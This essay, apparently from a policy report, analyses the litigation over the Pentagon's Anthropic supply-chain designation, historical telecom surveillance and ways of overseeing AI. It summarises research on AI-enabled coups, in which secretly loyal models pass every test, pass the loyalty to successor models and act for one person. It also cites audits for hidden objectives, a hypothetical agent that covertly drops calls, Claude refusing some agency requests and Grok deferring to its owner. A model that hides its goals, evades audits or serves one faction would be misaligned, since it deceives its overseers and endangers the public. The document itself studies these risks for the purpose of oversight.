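The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, allows the President to make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. No court has decided whether officials could use it to remove restrictions from an AI model. The regulations allow a company to reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a different product, and the Pentagon could have replied that Claude already existed and only the contract needed to change.

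Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, thought Hegseth's two threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger. The threats could be consistent, since an army can depend on a supplier it considers unreliable and may want either to control or to replace it. But the Pentagon later justified the designation by saying Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model. If officials really feared that, forcing the company to supply its models would have been reckless.

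Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. Michael, whose four-page memo justified the decision, emailed the company the following day that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

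Anthropic told the court that these measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, at least ten times the agreement's $200 million maximum. The government's leverage came mostly from its threat to cut Anthropic off from other customers, a much more severe step than cancelling a contract.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged one designation before Judge Lin in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The two laws define a supply chain risk similarly, but small differences in their wording had a large effect.

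| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
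| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Judge Lin held that Section 3252 is about hidden attacks, so a company that openly insists on a contract term isn't an "adversary". She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. It never explained why milder measures wouldn't work. Its regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the assessment himself.

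The Pentagon's reasons also changed. In mid-March Michael said that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Lin noted news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model in the spring. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

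The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchases during a conflict.

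In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState reports that he had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the majority read the law as concerning a supplier's actions, whatever its motives. Under this reading, it didn't matter that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court relied on Anthropic's control of training, its theoretical ability to push updates, and its past refusals.

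The evidence of refusals was thin. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. But the judges only had to decide whether the Pentagon's fears were reasonable, and they resolved ambiguities in its favour because national security was involved, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They accepted that a defence system using Claude might fail in combat, as well as Hegseth's wish for a clean break instead of a slow review of every system that used the model.

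Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the sabotage and malicious functions listed before it. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor can "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

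Both readings have some support in the text. Congress wrote "any person" in this law rather than "adversary", and someone can extract data without malice. But if every deliberate choice about how a product works is manipulation, the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add almost nothing. The National Law Review points out that a software company could become a supply chain risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

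The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, so the wording can't fully explain their different rulings. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over a contract term, not the company's public statements, and noted that years of advocacy had brought no retaliation. The courts differed partly because Judge Lin was also reviewing Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to other companies, which went much further than the exclusion before the appeals court. A buyer can drop a supplier for a legitimate reason and also punish it for speaking out.

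Their decisions about a hearing are harder to reconcile. Judge Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company could control Claude remotely. The D.C. Circuit said a chance to respond afterwards was enough. It treated the missing steps as harmless because they wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That reasoning gives a company the least protection when it needs it most, against an official who has already made up his mind.

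### What is still in force

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to any government contractor. Leon Panetta, a former head of the CIA, was among the request's supporters (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance.

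In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably hear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. No decision had been reported by 4 December.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it until the court rules otherwise. The California court's permanent injunction still blocks the other designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's wider boycott. The government appealed against an earlier, temporary injunction but had taken no further step against the permanent one as of mid-October, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

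The boundary between the two rulings is unclear. The surviving rule bars contractors from using Claude "as part of the performance" of a contract, which might or might not cover a missile maker's accounting software. The National Law Review expects that some contractors will give up all Anthropic products to be safe. If enough do, the Pentagon will get much of the boycott that the California court struck down.

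### Who decides how the military uses a model?

Americans elect a president to command the armed forces and a Congress to write the laws that bind them. Voters can remove both, but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also doesn't know the classified facts behind an order. If the makers of engines, radios and software could each add their own rules of war, commanders might have to check during a battle what each product could be used for. A company with worse motives than Anthropic could claim the same right. The concern about Elon Musk deciding whether Ukraine had Starlink coverage near Crimea also applies when another executive decides what an army's software may do.

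Anthropic's restrictions differed from Musk's decision because the company had written them down in advance and the Pentagon had operated under them. But Michael told the court that in December Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called the company in real time. Judge Lin saw this as flexibility, and it probably was. Still, a commander who has to phone a company for permission during an attack could fairly say the company has a veto.

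There are also strong reasons to let a supplier refuse. A developer usually knows better than its customers how its model fails. An engineer who knows that a bridge can't carry tanks shouldn't certify it for them, even though driving them across would be legal. Companies in a free country can ordinarily decline a sale, and that freedom matters most when the customer is the government.

A promise to stay within the law protects people least where the law is out of date. American agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analysts reading this data by hand could follow only a few people, but a model could combine the movements, purchases and posts of millions into a file on each of them, and the law would not have to change. A company that agrees to all lawful uses also accepts in advance whatever the government's lawyers later decide is lawful, perhaps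 in a secret opinion.

The limits on autonomous weapons are loose too. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban such weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite it.

These two principles conflict less than the lawsuits suggest. The government can decide how to fight and can buy its software elsewhere, and the company can refuse and lose the sale. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. Ending the contract in the ordinary way would have respected both principles.

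Whether a company may refuse to help the military is a harder question when no other company can supply what the military needs. If Larkfield alone could break an enemy's encryption and refused to do so during a war, the government could not turn to another supplier. Congress should decide in advance when the government may compel such a company to help and what it may require, because neither a company executive nor a defence secretary should make that decision alone.

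### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic had little way to check whether the Pentagon kept to its restrictions. The California court found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce by technical means. Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block requests, and Anthropic can't see the scores. After delivery, the company can't alter the model or shut it down. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the same point to the D.C. Circuit.

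The D.C. Circuit nevertheless described Anthropic as "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both courts have a point. Training can make a model refuse a recognisable request, such as an order to attack someone without human approval, even without a connection to the company. But surveillance can look like ordinary work when someone divides it into small tasks. A model asked to match two lists of addresses may have no way to know that the addresses belong to millions of Americans.

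Anthropic could therefore object to a forbidden use only if it heard about it from a leak, a business partner or the Pentagon itself. The company's restrictions gave it a reason to complain and perhaps end the contract, but they didn't let the public see what the military was doing.

Larkfield has much more control over the phone networks that run its agents, because it keeps replacing the model behind those agents. If it ran a military network in the same way, it could change the system in the middle of an operation, which is the danger Michael wrongly attributed to Claude. A supply chain designation might then be justified, but neither that nor a place on the FCC's Covered List would let anyone inspect the company.

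### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks hours after the government broke with Anthropic. OpenAI has published only extracts, which allow all lawful purposes but bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI announced a further term under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. The NSA and other military intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use it.

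OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and cleared staff. If so, it may be able to see and stop more than Anthropic could. In a leaked memo quoted in the California order, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won the business, which is a reason to give his opinion less weight. His criticism of the weapons limit is stronger, because a limit that applies only where the Pentagon's own policy requires human control would lapse if the Pentagon dropped that requirement.

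Other developers have disclosed less. According to press reports, xAI agreed in February to all lawful uses of its models on classified systems, and Google agreed in April to "any lawful government purpose". Google's terms reportedly say that its models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but give the company no veto over lawful operations. It is impossible to tell how binding these terms are without the full contracts.

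The Pentagon was evidently willing to put some limits on surveillance and weapons in writing. It seems to have cared more about who would make the final decisions. But OpenAI's filters, like Anthropic's training, are deliberate controls on what a model will do, so they could also count as manipulation under the D.C. Circuit's reading. A future defence secretary who disliked them might threaten OpenAI with the same designation.

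The two parties to a contract can also change it without asking anyone else. OpenAI added a protection to its agreement within days of announcing it, and a later revision could remove one. Even if Larkfield negotiated better terms than any of these companies, the people whose calls pass through its agents would learn about them only if Larkfield or the Pentagon chose to publish them.

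## Who checks the government that does the checking?

A company and a government agency can keep an arrangement secret for decades if it suits both of them. In Project SHAMROCK, American telegraph companies gave intelligence agencies copies of international telegrams from August 1945 until May 1975. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a Senate committee, led by Senator Frank Church, that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976.

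### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international telegram. The Army wanted to keep receiving foreign governments' messages in peacetime, so in August 1945 it sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies for them. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* reports that an official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused", but a vice president of Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the Attorney General ruled the plan illegal. The Army's men returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that failed to cooperate. ITT's president then agreed, and RCA's was willing too, as long as the Attorney General approved.

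The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The executives feared that the copying broke FCC rules and that their workers' union, which had often reported much smaller breaches, would report it. Only two or three people at RCA and Western Union knew of the arrangement at first. The committee found no proof that the Attorney General had approved the arrangement in 1945, but the copying began within weeks.

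In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The following June, his office asked Congress to make the arrangement legal. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in a closed session, though not unanimously, and Forrestal's representative did not want a debate on the Senate floor. The bill went no further, and the copying continued.

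The companies last asked for assurances in 1949. Later managers took over the arrangement and assumed someone had checked it. The NSA ran it from 1952, and the agency's former deputy director testified that, as far as he knew, no president after Truman had heard of it. In 1968, Western Union International's managers found a microfilm machine in their own transmission room. When they asked the courier what it was for, he said he worked for the Defense Department and didn't know.

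New technology made the programme much more intrusive. Until the early 1960s there were too many telegrams for anyone to search them by content. RCA then began storing its traffic on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search the tapes by computer for Americans on its "watch lists", which came to include civil rights and antiwar activists. The NSA never had a warrant. The companies never asked what it did with the telegrams, and it never told them. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

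Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. The NSA said the operation had stopped producing valuable intelligence and the risk of exposure had grown. The Church Committee began asking about SHAMROCK at around the same time but got no detailed answer until September. It reported that only three NSA officials had substantial knowledge of the operation (Church Committee, 1975). Its chairman, Senator Frank Church, read the findings aloud in public that November, over the agency's objections. In March 1976, just before the final report went to press, the Defense Department told the committee that the NSA had "discovered" another file. A Department of Justice task force investigated possible crimes in the agencies' electronic surveillance, but nobody stood trial over SHAMROCK.

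### The carriers after 2001

Partly because of these findings, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. The act created a secret court and required the government to get its approval for most wiretaps inside the United States aimed at foreign spies or terrorists. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to conduct surveillance without the court's approval. The agency intercepted some Americans' international calls and emails, and collected phone and internet records in bulk.

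Several carriers helped, but Qwest, a smaller one, reportedly refused to hand over its customers' call records without a court order. The New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005. Soon afterwards Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, produced documents about equipment in San Francisco that copied internet traffic into a locked room, which he said the NSA controlled.

Customers sued the carriers, and in April 2008 lawyers filed part of the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) as an exhibit. That July, Congress gave the carriers immunity. A judge had to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified that the company had helped with a counter-terrorism programme the President had authorised, and had been assured in writing that the programme was lawful. The judge could check whether substantial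 evidence supported the certificate, but not whether the surveillance had been legal. The Attorney General could instead certify that the company had not helped, and could stop the judge from revealing which certificate applied. A court dismissed the suits in June 2009.

The carriers had a reasonable case for protection. They had acted in an emergency on the government's written assurances, and secrecy rules prevented them from defending themselves in public. A company that lost such a suit might also refuse a lawful request in the next emergency. But Congress could have protected the carriers without ending the suits. Senators Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed replacing the carriers with the government as defendant, so that a court could still rule on the surveillance. The Senate voted this down. Customers could still sue the government directly, but a court dismissed the main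 case in 2019, largely because the evidence the customers needed was secret.

### How each protects the other

In both programmes the government protected the companies from the law, and the companies gave the government access to messages without their customers' knowledge. Larkfield could make a similar bargain. Suppose it tells the NSA about its attack on encryption. The agency wants to use the attack to read foreign messages, so it asks Larkfield not to warn the phone carriers. Larkfield agrees, since a warning would lead to questions about its new model. The carriers' customers therefore go on using weak encryption. If a journalist or a senator later asks about the model, the company can say that the matter is classified, and the agency can say that disclosure would help the country's enemies.

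This is conjecture, and the agencies behaved better in December 2026, when they warned the public about the weaknesses companies had found. But they chose what to disclose, and outsiders can't judge whether they disclosed enough.

The government can also come to depend on the companies it checks. The Townhall column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) mentions that several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing to the Genesis Mission, the government's programme to speed up science with AI. Officials who rely on that computing have a reason not to quarrel with the companies that supply it.

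Ordinary courts can do little about such a bargain. A court could review the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic because Anthropic sued, but a company that is happy with its bargain has no reason to sue.

### AI-enabled coups

The telegraph executives worried that their employees would report them. With advanced AI, people planning an abuse might need far fewer employees. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group, perhaps even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. Coups have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed.

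They describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government or military commander could replace people with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. Someone in charge of an AI developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, so that it passed every test and later acted on their behalf inside an army or a ministry. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass on the loyalty. Finally, a few people could use exclusive access to models much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power step by step.

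All three could apply to communications. Today, a president who wanted to cut off an opposition city's phones would need the help of carriers' engineers, any of whom could stall or call a reporter. If Larkfield's agents ran the networks, one instruction might be enough. A secretly loyal agent could route calls normally for years and then drop one party's calls on election day. A few officials with exclusive access to the attack on encryption could read their rivals' messages.

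Soldiers and officials have a recognised duty to refuse plainly illegal orders. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that current AI systems may lack the judgement to do so. A system that obeys every order could also enforce an unjust law perfectly. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that this could end civil disobedience, and that a company controlling such systems could have them enforce or ignore particular laws to suit its business.

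Davidson and his co-authors want developers to publish rules that forbid their models to help with a coup, and to apply those rules to their own executives and to governments. They also want outside teams to check models, training data and code for secret loyalties. They say security should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from using a model without safeguards, and several independent institutions should have access to the best models. They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier and never let one person control enough military AI to stage a coup.

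There is some evidence that auditors can find a secret loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. But the researchers did not try very hard to hide the aim from auditors, as a conspirator would.

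#### Doubts about the argument

Estimates of the likelihood of such a coup are mostly guesswork. The show notes for *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson on The Cognitive Revolution, put it at about 10% over the next 30 years. There is no record of past AI-enabled coups to test that number against.

The argument also assumes that an AI could take over a country and still obey its users. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter objects that the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it, so a system with its own aims could take power instead. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it makes a coup attempt no less dangerous for everyone else.

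*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more broadly that concentrated power is not enough for a catastrophe, and that anyone predicting one must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Replacing staff removes one of these, the staff's ability to refuse, but it does not explain why carriers would be unable to disconnect an agent, or why courts, state governments and rival companies would all fail at once.

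Human refusal was never a dependable safeguard either. People carried the telegrams out of the building for 30 years, most without knowing what the NSA was doing with them. In March 2004, senior Justice Department officials who understood the post-2001 programme prepared to resign over its legality, and Bush changed parts of it. Refusal seems to work when the people involved know what they are part of, but AI could reduce the number of people involved to almost none.

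### Legislative committees

A congressional committee can question officials under oath, demand documents from agencies and companies, and see classified material. The Church Committee exposed SHAMROCK with little expertise. One of its lawyers, Snider (1999), recalls in *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* that he and many of his colleagues were unfamiliar with foreign intelligence when he and one other staff member began investigating the NSA. The telegrams collected under SHAMROCK were easy to understand, but a committee examining Larkfield's model would need people who could read its training records and recognise a misleading answer.

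Overseers who know the truth may also be unable to tell the public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and added "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that the answer was false, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents to journalists.

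The new Congress may ask harder questions. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats after the November 2026 elections. He sees signs that mandatory reporting of AI incidents to Congress could win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Committees can also act without a new law by issuing subpoenas, which the President can't veto.

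### Inspectors general

Inspectors general work inside federal agencies and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Their access to files and staff lets them find abuses that no outsider would see. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Chuck Grassley of 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance, including several in which they had spied on partners or former partners.

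An inspector general can investigate only what he knows about. The NSA's inspector general was not told about the agency's post-9/11 surveillance programme until August 2002, ten months after it began. The job is also insecure. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September, a judge ruled that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

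An inspector general could examine how the NSA used Larkfield's attack, but not what Larkfield did with it for its own purposes.

### Courts with cleared advocates

For most of its history, the secret court created in 1978 heard only from the government. In 2009 the court learned that the NSA had for years been checking Americans' phone records against an "alert list" that included many numbers it had no right to use that way. That January, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (about 11%) met the court's standard of suspicion. The judges had approved the programme because they believed the agency's description of it.

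Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government. In 2018 such lawyers helped persuade a judge that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages were unlawful, partly because the FBI did not keep proper records of which searches concerned Americans. An appeals court agreed in 2019, and the FBI changed its rules.

These advocates can test the government's legal arguments well, but they must mostly rely on its account of the facts. In a case about AI, they would also need an engineer. Officials could exclude that engineer by refusing a security clearance, and courts rarely review such refusals.

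### Two approvals

Another safeguard is to require two independent offices to approve any dangerous use. American wiretap law does something similar by requiring a carrier's own employee to take part in an interception. In Britain, a minister and a senior judge must normally both approve a warrant to intercept messages, which is known as the double lock.

Requiring two approvals makes it harder for a minister acting alone to spy on a rival, but it offers less protection if both approvers rely on the same false information. In 2019 Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner concluded that MI5, the domestic security service, had stored intercepted data without proper safeguards. Ministers and judges had approved its warrants based on assurances that were wrong.

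A government order for Larkfield's agents to block or redirect calls could require a judge's approval, and carrying it out could require a separate key held by a carrier's engineer. The engineer would have to see the order, or they would be acting without knowing why, as the SHAMROCK couriers did. In an emergency, a judge might have to approve the order within hours. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that emergency AI systems shut down automatically after a set period and that an independent board be able to revoke their authorisation sooner. This would prevent a temporary measure from lasting for decades, as SHAMROCK did.

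### Published instructions

If a developer publishes the instructions it gives a model, anyone can check them for rules that favour a party or a person. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions after Grok brought up "white genocide" in replies in May 2025. That July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. Readers could see that xAI had since added an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and xAI removed it.

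The same week, the programmer Simon Willison found that a new version of Grok, when asked about Israel and the Palestinians, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering. He found nothing in its instructions telling it to do this, and suspected that the behavior came from the model's information about who owned xAI. A model can defer to one person without a written rule, and perhaps without anyone intending it. Published instructions can reveal a rule, but detecting deference that came from training requires an audit of the model itself. Outsiders would also need proof that a government agency was using the published version.

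### More than one overseer

SHAMROCK came to light because several institutions were investigating. A presidential commission on the CIA came across a reference to it and passed the documents to the Church Committee. Newspapers printed parts of the story that summer, while the committee was still pressing the NSA for an answer.

Suppose that each of three overseers has an even chance of noticing an abuse. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices is

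1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

If all three rely on the same briefing from the agency, the chance may be no better than 50%, or close to zero if the briefing is false. The secret court and the congressional committees both depended largely on the NSA's description of the phone records programme. Independent overseers of Larkfield would need different sources, such as the company's logs, the carriers' records and employees willing to talk. They would also need different people to appoint and dismiss them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump removed its three Democratic members.

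### A single government AI project

Some people want the government to do more than check AI developers. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, by the journalist Spencer Ackerman, called for nationalising them in October 2026. Researchers have paid more attention to a related idea, a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

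The best argument for a single centralised project is security. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND's conclusion that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A single project could also slow down without a domestic rival overtaking it. *AI centralization and the One Ring* mostly warns against centralised power, but concedes that high safety standards may be harder to coordinate among many developers.

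Davidson and Hadshar work at the research organisation Forethought, whose *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The essay accepts that one project would probably be harder for China to steal from, but notes that China might also try harder. A government that had justified the project as a race against China might also find it politically difficult to pause. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) observes that every major communications technology has brought calls for central management or state ownership.

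Hastings-Woodhouse sets out how to make a centralised project safer, without taking a position on whether to centralise. Technical staff would report on dangerous abilities at regular intervals, whenever computing grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model or widen its powers. An internal audit team would examine how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Employees could object anonymously through a representative, and someone would have to resolve the objection.

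For urgent warnings, she points to a system the government set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the President. In its first year, it cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system would quickly warn the White House about a weakness in encryption, but not the phone carriers.

Most of these safeguards would operate within the executive branch. The board would be the main exception, and its independence would depend on who could dismiss its members. Today a rival company might reproduce Larkfield's discovery, a private evaluator might publish a warning, and an engineer who resigned in protest could work elsewhere. A single government project would remove the first check and weaken the other two. Officials could also classify the attack on encryption, because the government would own any discovery its project made.

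Sharing control with other countries might restore some independent checks. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a coalition of democracies should run the first AGI project under a temporary agreement if the project might end up with the power of a world government. In a podcast interview, Forethought researchers discuss modelling an international project on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that Comsat managed. Foreign partners with votes and their own inspectors could object to an abuse that American officials had approved. But allied intelligence agencies keep one another's secrets, as Britain's did when it declined to name the algorithms affected by the 2026 encryption findings.
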